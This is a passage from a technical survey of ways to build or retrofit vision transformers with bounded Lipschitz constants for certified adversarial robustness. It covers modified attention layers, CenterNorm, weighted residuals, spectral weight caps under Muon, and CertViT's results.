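The dot-product models failed to train with more than 10 layers, whereas both L2 versions trained stably with 18, the most that fitted on one GPU. In a separate comparison with tuned learning rates, replacing the inner products with distances hardly changed accuracy, making the two matrices equal lowered it slightly, and dividing by the bound lowered it noticeably more. Deeper models recovered most of that loss.

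Those extra layers would be a problem for a certificate. Kim and colleagues divided by the bound to make the layer *invertible*, meaning one can recover its input from its output. The layer is invertible if its attention branch shrinks distances, but adding the input back still gives the layer a Lipschitz constant of up to 2. Sixteen of these attention steps can therefore have a combined bound of 65,536.

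They reported no results on images and no certified radii. Later work applied distance-based attention to vision, though not always for certification. *Mitigating Transformer Overconfidence via Lipschitz Regularization* (Ye, Ma and colleagues) proposed a Lipschitz-regularized transformer to reduce overconfidence in its predictions. *CertViT* (Gupta and Verma, 2023) considers L2 attention in the context of certifying pretrained vision transformers.

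### Scaled cosine similarity attention

*LipsFormer* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2023) instead controls the scores by ignoring the lengths of the token vectors. It replaces the inner product of a query and a key with the cosine of the angle between them, multiplied by a constant τ, so all scores lie between −τ and τ.

The cosine isn't defined for a vector of length zero, and it changes abruptly near zero, where a tiny move can reverse the direction. The usual remedy is a small positive number ε in the denominator, which turns each projected token u into

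u / √(‖u‖² + ε).

This normalization has a Lipschitz constant of 1/√ε, which it reaches at u = 0.

Normalizing only the queries and keys does not give a finite Lipschitz constant for unrestricted inputs. With the tokens 0, a and −a from the impossibility proof and all matrices equal to 1, the first token's sensitivity approaches 1/3 + 2aτ/(3√ε) as a grows. This is proportional to a for large a, instead of a², but it is still unbounded because the values are as far apart as before. A finite constant also requires bounded values, which the same normalization provides.

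If all three are normalized, the matrices have spectral norm 1, and a constant ν multiplies the output, these limits give the bound

L ≤ (ν/√ε) · (√n + τ(√n + 1)).

The first √n accounts for the change in the values when the attention weights are fixed. The rest accounts for the change in the weights, because the total weight that moves is at most the largest change in any score, and no value vector has length greater than 1.

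A larger τ raises the bound, and a larger ε lowers it. For a token to give half of its attention to one of 197 tokens, that token's score must be about 5.3 higher than all the others, so τ has to be at least 2.6. With τ at 2.6 and ν at 1, the bound is about 53/√ε. That is 530 if ε is 0.01 and 53,000 if ε is one millionth, a typical value when ε is used only to prevent division by zero. But a larger ε also shortens small tokens much more than large ones, so the score again depends on length.

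*LipsFormer* was designed to train stably. Qi, Wang and Zhang (2023) explain in *Understanding Optimization of Deep Learning via Jacobian Matrix and Lipschitz Constant* that dot-product attention and normalization layers have large Lipschitz constants compared with convolutions, and that unstable training often coincides with a rapid rise in the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. The redesigned model also uses a different normalization layer and weighted residual additions, and it trained without the usual warmup phase of small steps. One version reached 82.7% accuracy on ImageNet, and another, with 24 million parameters, reached 83.5%.

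Those are good accuracies for small models trained on ImageNet alone, so a vision transformer can have a finite Lipschitz constant without losing much accuracy. The results don't show how accuracy changes when the constant has to be small enough for a certificate.

The 82.7% model builds on Swin, a vision transformer that computes attention only within small windows of the image, usually 7 × 7 patches. This helps with the bound because n is then the number of tokens in a window, 49. The windows in one layer don't overlap, so the layer's constant is the largest constant of any window, and a larger image adds windows without raising it.

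### Orthogonal matrices inside attention

*Certifiably Robust Transformers with 1-Lipschitz Self-Attention* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2023), submitted to ICLR, aims to provide robustness certificates. Its attention layer, One-Lipschitz Self-Attention (OLSA), uses orthogonal matrices for all its linear steps. To bound the whole layer, Xu and colleagues used a weighted sum of the Lipschitz constants of each element of the softmax.

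Orthogonal matrices remove one source of slack in the Lipschitz bound because they neither stretch nor shrink a token. A single head can only approximate this, since its value matrix reduces 768 numbers to 64. Luo and colleagues call such a matrix semi-orthogonal and show that it preserves distances in some directions and removes them in others. However, the value matrices of ViT-Base's twelve heads together form a 768 × 768 matrix, which can be fully orthogonal.

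Orthogonal matrices alone can't make attention Lipschitz, because the impossibility theorem applies to them too. A Lipschitz constant of 1 therefore also requires limiting the size of the tokens or using a score other than the plain inner product.

Xu and colleagues tested OLSA on three language tasks: classifying Yelp reviews as positive or negative, doing the same for film reviews (SST), and deciding whether two questions have the same meaning (QQP). The table gives the certified ℓ2 radii, measured in the space of word vectors for Yelp and SST and in the space of BERT's internal vectors for QQP.

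| Task | Model | OLSA | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 3-layer transformer | 1.733 | 0.061 |
| SST | 3-layer transformer | 0.979 | 0.110 |
| QQP | OLSA classifier on top of BERT | 0.368 | 0.071 |

The radii are 5 to 28 times as large as before. Since both methods were measured in the same vector space, this is strong evidence that designing attention for certification works better than certifying it afterwards.

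The numbers are weak evidence about images, though, because word vectors, unlike pixel values, have no fixed scale. Doubling every word vector and halving the first matrix applied to them doubles the certified radius without changing the classifier's answers. The tests also used only three layers, so they don't show how the method would perform at the depth of ViT-Base.

### Limiting the attention that a token receives

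Several of these bounds contain the factor √n because softmax limits only the total attention weight that each token assigns, so every token can still assign all of its weight to the same token.

Sinkhorn attention, which Sander and colleagues introduced in 2022, also limits the total weight that a token receives. It repeatedly rescales the rows and then the columns of the attention table until both sum to 1. Averaging tokens with such a table can't increase the ℓ2 distance between two sets of tokens, so for fixed attention weights the √n disappears. (After a finite number of rounds the sums are only approximately 1, and a strict certificate has to include the remaining error.)

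Pethick (2026), in *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model*, derived a bound for the whole layer, with normalized inputs:

L ≤ (1 + 2B · exp(4B)) · ‖W_V‖ · ‖W_O‖.

B accounts for the query and key matrices and the token size. The number of tokens doesn't appear in the formula, but B is in the exponent. If both matrix norms are 1, the bound is 1.3 for B = 0.1, about 110 for B = 1, and about 11,900 for B = 2. The bound is therefore small only if the scores vary little, which keeps attention close to a plain average. Castin and colleagues' token-independent bound for dot-product attention has a similar drawback.

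Pethick needed Lipschitz layers for a different purpose, to build models that apply the same block many times. The paper reports certified radii, but only for a feed-forward block on an artificial ten-class task, without attention or images.

### Gradient-flow attention

The layers so far limit the scores or the attention weights. Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, keep the ordinary softmax of inner products and change what the layer does with the result. Let x be the token to update (the query token) and y₁, …, yₙ the tokens it attends to (the context). The layer computes

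x′ = x − η · Σ pⱼ A yⱼ, with pⱼ proportional to exp(x · A yⱼ).

One matrix A serves both for the scores and as the value matrix, and η is a positive step size.

This formula is a step of gradient descent. The sum in it is the gradient of

λ(x) = log((1/n) · Σ exp(x · A yⱼ)),

a smooth convex function of x that is high where x matches the context closely. The layer moves x a short distance downhill on λ. Mathematicians call the continuous version of this movement a gradient flow, and a single finite step an explicit Euler step.

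To see why the step is 1-Lipschitz, consider its derivative with respect to x, which is

I − η · Cov(A y).

Here I is the identity matrix and Cov(A y) is the covariance matrix of the vectors A yⱼ under the attention weights. The same variance leaves dot-product attention without a Lipschitz bound, but in this derivative it is multiplied by −η. If M is the length of the longest vector A yⱼ, the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix lie between 0 and M². With η at most 2/M², the eigenvalues of the derivative lie between −1 and 1, so the step can't increase the distance between two versions of x.

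With the context 0, 10 and −10 and A = 1, the variance at x = 0 is about 66.7, which is also the sensitivity of ordinary attention at that point. M² is 100, so η can be at most 0.02. With η = 0.02, the derivative at x = 0 is 1 − 0.02 × 66.7, or about −0.33.

To keep the bound, the layer can make only small updates. It can move x by at most η · M, which is at most 2/M. If the tokens have length 27.7, as they do after LayerNorm in ViT-Base, and A is the identity, no token moves by more than 0.07. Making A smaller allows larger updates but also brings the scores closer together, so the layer can't both attend sharply and change a token substantially. The direction of the update is also restricted, because the value matrix can no longer be chosen freely and the step always moves in a direction that decreases λ.

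The permitted step size η also depends on the largest token that can reach the layer. When Kim and colleagues considered limiting the inputs of dot-product attention, they warned that each layer receives tokens from a different region, whose size depends on all the layers before it. Furuya and colleagues acknowledge that this region is hard to estimate precisely, so one can't yet calculate a valid η directly from the weights of a deep network.

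### Why a constant of 1 for one token does not certify an image

The constant of 1 applies when x changes and the context stays fixed. An attacker who changes an image can alter every patch, and therefore every token's context.

The class token, the only token that the classification head reads, illustrates the gap. It starts out the same for every image, so if it is the query and the patches are the context, changing the pixels doesn't change the query. The pixels affect the prediction only through the context, which the constant of 1 doesn't cover.

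Furuya and colleagues give a second constant, C, for changes to the context, measured by the Wasserstein-1 distance. For two token sets of equal size, this is the average distance the tokens have to move to turn one set into the other. If a perturbation of ℓ2 size ε reaches the 196 patch tokens through a 1-Lipschitz patch embedding, the tokens move by at most ε/√196, or ε/14, on average, and the final class token moves by at most C · ε/14. The network is therefore 1-Lipschitz from image to class token if C is at most 14.

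They prove that C is finite but give no value for it, stating only that it depends on the region containing the tokens and on the number of layers. C can be large because one of the n context tokens may hold nearly all the attention weight. Moving that token by a distance d changes the context by only d/n, but it moves the weighted average by almost the full length of A·d. Relative to the change in the context, the layer amplifies the movement by a factor of up to n. If C must hold for any number of tokens, only the range of the scores limits this amplification. If all scores lie between −S and S, one token can hold up to exp(2S) times an equal share of the weight, which is about 22,000 times for S = 5.

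A layer that is 1-Lipschitz in all tokens jointly would avoid the second constant. Furuya and colleagues point to a related paper, *Globally 1-Lipschitz Attention Without Sequence-Length Dependence* (2026), an anonymous ICLR submission that also starts from convex gradient flows but builds its layer from proximal maps. For a convex function λ, the proximal map sends x to the point z that minimizes

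λ(z) + ‖z − x‖² / (2η).

The proximal step balances lowering λ against staying close to x. Unlike the Euler step, it is 1-Lipschitz for every positive η, so the layer doesn't require a bound on the size of its inputs. If λ is convex in all the tokens together, the guarantee covers a simultaneous change to the whole image, for any number of tokens. However, each use of the layer requires solving a minimization problem, unless λ is chosen so that the problem has a closed-form solution.

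### What the approximation theorem guarantees

Furuya and colleagues prove a universal approximation theorem for Lipschitz-constrained transformers, which addresses the concern that tight constraints leave only networks too simple to be useful. The theorem covers any function that maps a query and a context to a single number and is 1-Lipschitz in the query and C-Lipschitz in the context on a closed and bounded region. For any error tolerance, some transformer made of gradient-flow attention and a matching type of MLP satisfies the same two Lipschitz limits and stays within that tolerance of the function everywhere in the region.

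The proof uses a version of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, a classical result on when a family of functions can approximate all others of some kind. It requires two properties:

- *Combining networks.* The larger of two networks' outputs, and the smaller, must again be the output of a network in the family. Furuya and colleagues show this by running two networks side by side within a single wider one. Two parallel attention layers become two consecutive layers in the wider network.
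- *Matching two points.* Given any two inputs and any two target values whose difference is within what the Lipschitz limits allow, some network must produce exactly those values.

One can then fit the target function at pairs of points and assemble these pieces by taking maxima and minima.

The theorem is encouraging for certification because it means that gradient-flow attention does not in principle rule out any function of this kind. However, it doesn't establish how many layers or how much width a good approximation needs, or whether training would find one. It also covers only functions with a single output. This is enough for two classes, where the difference between the scores decides the prediction, but the proof doesn't extend to vectors of several scores because they have no natural maximum or minimum.

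Another gap between the theorem and a usable certificate is that the theorem's family includes every network whose true Lipschitz constants stay within the limits. The bounds computed from a network's matrices may still exceed those limits, and a certificate can use only what can be computed. Furuya and colleagues name explicit, easily computed bounds as the next step, and they report no experiments.

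### The layers compared

The table lists the ℓ2 bounds for n tokens. The bounds for L2 attention and cosine attention are for matrices of spectral norm 1, and the L2 attention bound is for twelve heads of width 64.

| Layer | Bound | Dependence on n | Restriction on the matrices | Tested on | Image certificates reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 attention | 82 for n = 197 | √n times slightly less than log n | Same matrix for queries and keys | Character prediction | No |
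| Scaled cosine similarity attention | (ν/√ε)(√n + τ(√n + 1)), with normalized values | √n | Limited spectral norms | ImageNet accuracy, training stability | No |
| OLSA | 1 by design | None | Orthogonal | Yelp, SST, QQP | No, only for word and BERT vectors |
| Sinkhorn attention | 1 + 2B · exp(4B), if value and output norms are 1 | None, but exponential in B | Limited spectral norms | Vision, language and 3D-shape tasks, by Sander and colleagues | No |
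| Gradient-flow attention | 1 for the query, unspecified C for the context | None, but C depends on token size and depth | Same matrix for scores and values, limited step size | No experiments | No |

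## Bounding the other layers and the weights

Certifying a transformer requires more than a finite bound for attention, because the rest of the block also increases the overall bound. LayerNorm can amplify a change enormously, GELU can amplify it slightly, and each residual addition can double it. Every weight matrix also contributes its spectral norm, which can grow during training.

### CenterNorm in place of LayerNorm

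LayerNorm subtracts a token's mean and divides the result by its standard deviation. Leaving aside the learned scale, *LipsFormer* gives its derivative as

(1/s) · (I − 11ᵀ/D)(I − yyᵀ/‖y‖²),

where y is the token after the subtraction, s is its standard deviation, D is its width and 1 is a vector of ones. The two matrices in brackets are projections, which never lengthen a vector. The gain is therefore 1/s, and it grows without limit as the token's entries become equal.

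Suppose the 768 entries of one token alternate between 0.501 and 0.499, and a second token has the two values swapped. The tokens are 0.055 apart. LayerNorm turns both into alternating rows of 1 and −1, which are 55 apart, so it multiplies the distance by 1,000.

LayerNorm implementations usually add a small number to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. Kim and colleagues proved that this gives LayerNorm a finite Lipschitz constant, but the constant is large. If the added number is 10⁻⁶, the ℓ2 gain reaches 1,000 for a token whose entries are all equal. ViT-Base has 25 LayerNorms, which together can contribute a factor of about 10⁷⁵ to the product bound.

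*LipsFormer* replaces LayerNorm with CenterNorm, which subtracts the mean but doesn't divide:

CenterNorm(x) = γ · D/(D − 1) · (x − mean(x)) + β.

Here γ and β are the learned scale and shift. With γ at 1, the Lipschitz constant is D/(D − 1), or 1.0013 for tokens of width 768. *LipsFormer* rounds this to 1, but 25 such layers in a row have a combined constant of 1.033, which a strict certificate has to include. *LIPSHIFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) uses CenterNorm in a certified vision model without attention. It leaves out the factor D/(D − 1) and takes the largest absolute value in γ as the layer's constant.

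The bounds for dot-product attention depend on a maximum token norm, which LayerNorm provides but CenterNorm does not. Without LayerNorm, a designer has to derive that maximum from the weights or use an attention layer whose bound holds for tokens of any norm, such as L2 attention.

### Activation functions

GELU's slope peaks at 1.1289 when the input is √2. *LipsFormer* lists GELU as 1-Lipschitz, but Luo and colleagues give the constant as about 1.13. Using 1 instead of 1.13 would overstate the certified radii by a factor of about two in a stack of twelve blocks whose branches otherwise have a constant of 1.

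Dividing GELU's output by 1.1289 reduces its Lipschitz constant to 1. ReLU already has a constant of 1, but it erases any difference between two negative inputs. A network with a fixed Lipschitz bound can't easily recover the lost difference in later layers, because amplifying what remains would use up the bound.

Menon and colleagues therefore use MaxMin, which splits the entries into pairs and puts the larger number of each pair first. It turns (−5, 3) into (3, −5), whereas ReLU gives (0, 3). Since MaxMin only reorders the entries, it preserves the length of the vector and of any perturbation too small to change the order within a pair.

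### Weighted residual additions

A residual addition x + f(x) has a Lipschitz bound of 1 + Lip(f), where Lip(f) is the Lipschitz constant of the branch f. ViT-Base has two of these additions in each of its twelve blocks, so if every branch has a constant of 1, their bounds multiply to the 2²⁴, or 16.8 million, mentioned earlier. With that bound, a margin of 10 certifies an ℓ2 radius of only 0.0000004.

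The network reaches this bound only if, in every block, a change in the input changes the branch's output in the same direction. For example, x + f(x) doubles every distance if f(x) = x but reduces every distance to zero if f(x) = −x. The product bound has to allow for the first case unless more is known about the branches.

*LipsFormer* multiplies each branch by a small trainable number α, which starts at a value such as 0.1 or 0.2. If each branch has a constant of 1, the bound for 24 additions at these starting values is 1.1²⁴ ≈ 9.8 or 1.2²⁴ ≈ 79.

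A weighted average does better. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, adopted the form

(1 − α) · x + α · f(x), with α = 1/24 for 24 additions,

from earlier work by Large and colleagues. If Lip(f) is 1, the bound is (1 − α) + α = 1, regardless of depth. But this works only if the branches really do have small constants. With a constant of 2 for every branch, the bound for 24 additions is 2.7. With a constant of 10 it is about 2,100, and with 100 it is about 10¹⁷.

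### Holding the weights down during training

The Lipschitz constant of each branch depends on its weight matrices. *LipsFormer* scales these matrices to a spectral norm of 1 before training but doesn't constrain the norm during training, so its small initial Lipschitz bound can grow. When Newhouse and colleagues trained a version of it, the residual weights on the attention branches rose from about 0.04 to about 0.5.

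They compared seven ways of controlling the matrices, each applied after every training step. All change a matrix's singular values, the factors by which it stretches vectors in different directions.

| Method | Effect on the singular values | Kept the norm within a preset limit |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | Shrinks all of them by the same percentage | Yes, with Muon |
| Spectral weight decay | Shrinks the largest | No preset limit |
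| Spectral normalization | Divides all of them so that the largest meets the limit | Yes |
| Stiefel projection | Pushes all of them towards the same value | Yes |
| Spectral hammer | Sets the largest to the limit | No |
| Spectral soft cap | Lowers the large ones and barely changes the small ones | Yes, with Muon |
| Spectral hard cap | Cuts those above the limit down to it, approximately | Yes, with Muon |

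Muon is an optimizer that limits the spectral norm of each weight update. AdamW, the usual choice for transformers, scales the update of each weight separately, which limits individual entries but doesn't directly limit the spectral norm. If every entry of a 768 × 768 matrix increases by the learning rate η, the spectral norm of the update is 768η. Muon instead takes the running average of the gradients for a whole matrix, sets all the singular values of that average to about 1, and multiplies the result by η. The update then has a spectral norm of about η, so no singular value of the weight matrix can grow by more than about η in one step.

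This turns weight decay into a strict limit. In each step, decay of strength λ multiplies the norm w by 1 − λη, and the update adds at most η. The two effects balance when

w = w(1 − λη) + η,

which gives w = 1/λ. A matrix that starts below 1/λ can never exceed it. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, proved a version that allows for errors in Muon's approximation. The limit can still be far too high for certification, however. With their λ of 0.0005, it is about 2,000 for each matrix. They call the limit a structural property "rather than a tight robustness certificate".

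Without weight decay or a cap on the weights, Muon doesn't keep them bounded, since many small updates can add up. *Musec* (2026) lists unbounded weight growth among Muon's problems and proposes clipping only the large singular values of the averaged gradient. This makes training more stable, but it limits only the updates, so a certificate would still need a bound on the weights.

### The spectral soft cap and the spectral hammer

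Newhouse and colleagues designed the spectral soft cap for Muon. Computing all the singular values after every step would be slow, so they apply two polynomials to the matrix, which act on every singular value x at once:

p₁(x) = x − αx³, followed by p₂(x) = x + αx³.

Here α is the strength of the cap, not the residual weight. The cubic terms nearly cancel for small x but not for large x. Suppose the limit is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, so one update can raise a singular value from 1 to 1.1. An α of about 0.159 brings 1.1 back to 1 and changes 0.5 only to 0.498. Spectral normalization would divide the whole matrix by 1.1, reducing 0.5 to 0.455.

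There is provably always a smallest α that keeps the norm within the limit, and a program can find it by solving a fourth-degree equation. The learning rate usually falls during training, and α falls with it. The spectral hard cap instead has a fixed approximation error, which can build up late in training when the updates become small.

The spectral hammer is designed for AdamW, whose updates tend to be concentrated in a few directions. It sets the weight matrix's largest singular value to the limit. If an update raises several singular values above the limit, the hammer corrects only one of them, so it doesn't guarantee that the matrix stays within the limit.

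The guarantees also assume accurate arithmetic. In the largest experiments, spectral normalization used a two-step estimate in low precision, and the norms exceeded the limit by around 10%. A certificate must therefore use norms recomputed accurately after training.

### Small networks on CIFAR-10 and Shakespeare

Newhouse and colleagues first trained about 1,600 small MLPs on CIFAR-10 and 800 transformers on Shakespeare's text. With weight decay or spectral normalization, Muon reached a lower loss at a lower Lipschitz bound than AdamW on both tasks. Among the methods tested with Muon on CIFAR-10, only spectral normalization and the two caps came within one percentage point of weight decay's accuracy.

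They then attacked two of the MLPs, both with about 45% accuracy on unperturbed images. One was trained using Muon with the soft cap and had a bound of 15.2, and the other was trained using AdamW with weight decay and had a bound of 7,618.8. The Muon MLP lost accuracy more slowly as the ℓ2 norm of the attack grew.

The paper doesn't report certified accuracy, but its bounds can be converted to ℓ2 bounds for the margin formula. It measures vectors by their RMS norm, which is the ℓ2 norm divided by the square root of the number of entries. For a network with 3,072 inputs and 10 output scores, multiplying the RMS bound by √(10/3,072) gives the ℓ2 bound, which is 0.87 for the first network and 435 for the second. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, certifying the usual radius of 36/255 requires a margin of 0.17 for the first network and 87 for the second.

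The Shakespeare transformers had 2 million parameters, three blocks and no LayerNorm, and they predicted the next character. One with a Lipschitz bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy and a loss of 1.29. The lowest loss among these models was 1.20, at a bound of 6.02. A larger standard transformer, trained with AdamW for more than twice as many steps, had a loss of 1.47, although Newhouse and colleagues caution that this baseline may not be well tuned. A small transformer can therefore perform well on a simple task under a tight bound.

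### Scaling to 145 million parameters

The larger models had 145 million parameters and predicted the next token (here, a word or part of a word) in FineWeb, a collection of internet text. The baseline came from a public contest to train such a model as fast as possible, so it was well tuned. The constrained models used weighted residual additions, GELU divided by 1.1289, and no LayerNorm.

| Model | Limit on each matrix | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Largest activation |
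|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained baseline | None | None | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| *LipsFormer*, retrained on text | None | 10¹³⁰ | 30.1% | 61 |
| Spectral normalization | 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| Spectral hard cap | 8 | 10¹⁰⁵ | 34.8% | 71 |
| Spectral soft cap | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| Spectral normalization | 8 | 10¹³⁴ | 36.2% | 103 |
| Spectral normalization | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |

The last model matched the baseline but trained on 2.8 billion tokens of text instead of 0.7 billion. The constrained design failed to train without any limit on the weights.

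The bound grows so fast because of how the tokens' size enters it. The calculation first limits how large the tokens can become at each layer and then uses those sizes to bound attention. These models divide the attention scores by d instead of √d, where d is the width of a head. If queries, keys and values have RMS norms of at most q, k and v, the attention formula has a bound of

max(1, v · max(q, k)).

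If every matrix has a norm of 1, no token exceeds an RMS norm of 1, and every attention layer keeps a bound of 1. The final scaling of the scores accounts for most of the bound of 10. If the norm limit is 8 instead, two matrices in a row can enlarge a token by a factor of 64. Even with a residual weight of 1/24, the permitted token size can more than triple at each residual addition and reach about 10¹³ after 24 additions. The attention bound grows with the square of this size.

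On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation in any constrained model was 292. This is far from the bound's worst case, so the models' true Lipschitz constants may be much smaller than the bound. But testing on ordinary tokens can't rule out a sensitive input, and a bound of 10¹⁰⁵ or more is too large to give a useful certificate at any margin.

A limit of 1 on the matrices also prevents sharp attention. If queries and keys have RMS norms of at most 1, dividing their dot products by d keeps all scores between −1 and 1. With 197 tokens, one token can then receive at most 3.6% of the attention weight. This may explain part of the fall in accuracy to 21.2%.

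### From text to images

The constraints on the weights don't depend on what the tokens represent, so they would work in a vision transformer without modification. Images even suit the calculation better in one respect. It requires the first tokens to have an RMS norm of at most 1. The 768 values in an image patch lie between 0 and 1, so an orthogonal patch embedding meets this requirement automatically. (The position vectors would add to the size, and the model would have to scale the sum.)

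The bound also has a clearer meaning for images than for text. For images, it limits how much the output can change when pixels change, which is what a certificate is about, whereas for text it covers only small changes to word vectors. Suppose a vision transformer has a Lipschitz bound of 10 in the norm used by Newhouse and colleagues, which is the largest RMS norm of any token. If the patch embedding is 1-Lipschitz, the tokens have width 768, and ten class scores are read from one token, the model's ℓ2 bound is 10 × √(10/768), or about 1.1, which is small enough for useful certificates.

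Newhouse and colleagues tested no transformer on images, so we don't know whether such a model would classify them accurately. Their next-token accuracies don't carry over to image classification, because choosing among tens of thousands of tokens is a different task from choosing among ten classes.

Yan and colleagues trained vision transformers with Muon on CIFAR-10 images perturbed by an attack. The table gives the empirical robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 for models trained against that kind of attack. SGD, the simplest standard optimizer, follows the gradient without rescaling it.

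| Model | SGD | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 31.0% | 30.4% | 12.1% |
| ViT-Large | 34.3% | 31.8% | 12.9% |

The AdamW models classified fewer than 18% of unperturbed images correctly, so they had largely failed to train. Muon's advantage over AdamW here is mainly that it trains more stably. SGD did slightly better than Muon without controlling the spectral norm of its updates, so these results don't show that Muon's control of that norm makes a vision transformer more robust.

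### Penalizing singular values instead of limiting them

*SpecFormer* takes a softer approach. It leaves the architecture unchanged and adds a penalty to the training loss,

λ · Σ (σ_Q² + σ_K² + σ_V²),

where σ_Q, σ_K and σ_V are the largest singular values of a head's query, key and value matrices, the sum runs over all heads and layers, and λ sets the strength. Power iteration estimates the singular values cheaply. Ordinary training takes about 1.5 times as long as without the penalty, and adversarial training about 2.5 times as long.

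The table gives empirical robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD attacks. The attack used two steps at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 on models with ordinary training, and 20 steps at 8/255 on models with adversarial training. DeiT-Tiny and ConViT-Tiny are variants of the small vision transformer.

| Model | Training | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Small | Ordinary | 22.4% | 29.5% |
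| DeiT-Tiny | Ordinary | 14.5% | 18.1% |
| ConViT-Tiny | Ordinary | 20.3% | 20.5% |
| ViT-Small | Adversarial | 35.5% | 31.9% |
| DeiT-Tiny | Adversarial | 38.7% | 51.1% |
| ConViT-Tiny | Adversarial | 33.6% | 41.6% |

The penalty helped in most of these cases but made the adversarially trained ViT-Small less robust. A two-step attack is also a weak test. Models trained with JaSMin, the softmax penalty of Yudin and colleagues, did far worse under AutoAttack than under a four-step attack, and *SpecFormer* didn't use AutoAttack.

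*SpecFormer* reports no certified accuracy. Its penalty discourages large singular values but sets no limit on them, and doesn't cover the MLPs, LayerNorm or the residual additions. One could measure the singular values after training and insert them into the paper's local bound for attention, but that bound is very loose. For one ViT-Base head with matrices of spectral norm 1, it gives about 12 billion, while the formula of Castin and colleagues gives about 4,700.

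## Lowering the Lipschitz bound of a pretrained transformer

Large vision transformers are expensive to train, so most users start from published weights. Lowering the Lipschitz bound of an existing model would remove the need to train a new one under constraints. The main attempt is *CertViT*, which Kavya Gupta and Sagar Verma presented at an ICML workshop in 2023. *CertViT* replaces the attention layers, shrinks the weights while keeping each layer's outputs close to the originals, and then fine-tunes the whole network. It lowered the computed bounds by up to 29 orders of magnitude, but only two of fourteen ImageNet models could then certify any images.

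### Swapping the attention layers

Standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, so Gupta and Verma first replace it with L2 attention, which compares tokens by distance. They freeze all the other layers in the blocks and train only the new attention layers for 40 to 70 epochs. L2 attention uses one matrix for both queries and keys, which reduces ViT-B/8, a ViT-Base with 8 × 8 pixel patches, from 86.4 to 78.8 million parameters.

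Replacing dot-product attention with an attention layer that has a finite Lipschitz bound lowered accuracy on unperturbed images by only 0.1 to 1.7 percentage points across the fourteen ImageNet models. A pretrained vision transformer can therefore adapt to the new layer, even though its other weights were trained with dot-product attention.

But the bound, though finite, is too large to be useful. For ViT-B/16 with L2 attention, it is 1.4 × 10²⁹, so a margin of 10 certifies a radius of about 5 × 10⁻²⁹.

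### Shrinking the weights while preserving the outputs

The next step comes almost unchanged from a network compression method in *Sparsifying Networks via Subdifferential Inclusion* (Verma and Pesquet, 2021). The method sets as many weights as possible to zero without changing what each layer computes. On CIFAR-10, removing 90% of the weights of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, lowered its accuracy only from 94.6% to 92.8%.

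For each layer of the original network, the method records the inputs and outputs on training images. It then looks for the weight matrix W with the smallest sum of absolute entries, while keeping the average squared error on every batch below a tolerance η. The error takes the activation function into account, so with ReLU, for example, a neuron whose original output was zero may receive any negative input, because its output will still be zero. The original weights have no error, so at least one matrix always meets the tolerance.

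The Douglas–Rachford algorithm solves this problem by repeating three steps, starting with Ŵ equal to the original weights:

W = shrink(Ŵ), which moves every entry towards zero by β and stops at zero

W̃ = the closest matrix to 2W − Ŵ that meets the condition on the outputs

Ŵ ← Ŵ + λ · (W̃ − W)

Suppose a layer has a single weight, W = 1, and any value between 0.5 and 1.5 meets the condition. Let β = 0.1 and λ = 1. The first step shrinks W to 0.9. The second step moves it the same distance again, to 0.8, which is still allowed. The third step lowers Ŵ from 1 to 0.9. These steps repeat until W reaches 0.5, the smallest allowed value.

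*CertViT* prints the last step with W − W̃ instead of W̃ − W. With that sign, Ŵ would rise to 1.1 in the first round and then keep growing. Verma and Pesquet give the correct sign, as does the general treatment in *A Proximal Decomposition Method for Solving Convex Variational Inverse Problems* (2008). The sign in *CertViT* is probably a misprint, since the reported bounds fell.

A more serious problem is that the Lipschitz bound depends on the spectral norm, and the sum of absolute entries is a poor proxy for it. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) has a sum of 4 and a spectral norm of 1.41. Replacing the −1 with zero lowers the sum to 3 but raises the spectral norm to 1.62. The method also has no target for the bound. One chooses β and η and finds out the bound afterwards, whereas the spectral caps that Newhouse and colleagues tested use a limit chosen in advance.

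Preserving the outputs also limits how far the spectral norm can fall. If two training inputs are a distance of 1 apart and the original layer sends them to outputs 5 apart, any layer that reproduces those outputs has a spectral norm of at least 5. The method can therefore remove only the stretching in directions in which the training data hardly vary.

The theory doesn't fully cover transformers either. It assumes that the activation function never decreases and never has a slope above 1. GELU violates both conditions, since it falls slightly for inputs below about −0.75 and its slope reaches 1.13. The convergence proof therefore applies to layers with no activation function directly after them, such as the value matrices, but not to the first layer of each MLP.

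Gupta and Verma run the algorithm on all layers in parallel, giving each layer the inputs it received in the original network. Small errors in successive layers can therefore add up, and a final round of fine-tuning recovers some of the lost accuracy.

The procedure would be hard to reproduce exactly because the paper gives two sets of values for its main settings. The main text gives β = 0.01 and η = 0.1 for the small transformers, but the appendix gives β = 0.1 or 0.2 and η = 0.01. A typical entry in a 768 × 768 orthogonal matrix has magnitude about 0.036. Shrinking by β = 0.01 would trim such an entry, while shrinking by β = 0.2 would set almost the whole matrix to zero and leave the second step to restore it.

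### Results on small transformers

Gupta and Verma first tested the method on four small transformers of 1 to 9 million parameters. They trained these themselves with L2 attention, so the models aren't pretrained in the usual sense. The test radius was 1.58 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 36/255 for the other datasets. Cells with an arrow give the values before and after the treatment.

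| Dataset | Accuracy | Accuracy under PGD attack | Lipschitz bound | Certified accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.6% → 97.8% | 63.4% → 64.2% | 1.4 × 10¹³ → 1.2 | 54.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.4% → 75.1% | 33.7% → 42.7% | 8.2 × 10¹⁶ → 9.1 | 33.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 55.3% → 46.2% | 15.4% → 21.6% | 6.3 × 10¹⁴ → 12.1 | 9.1% |
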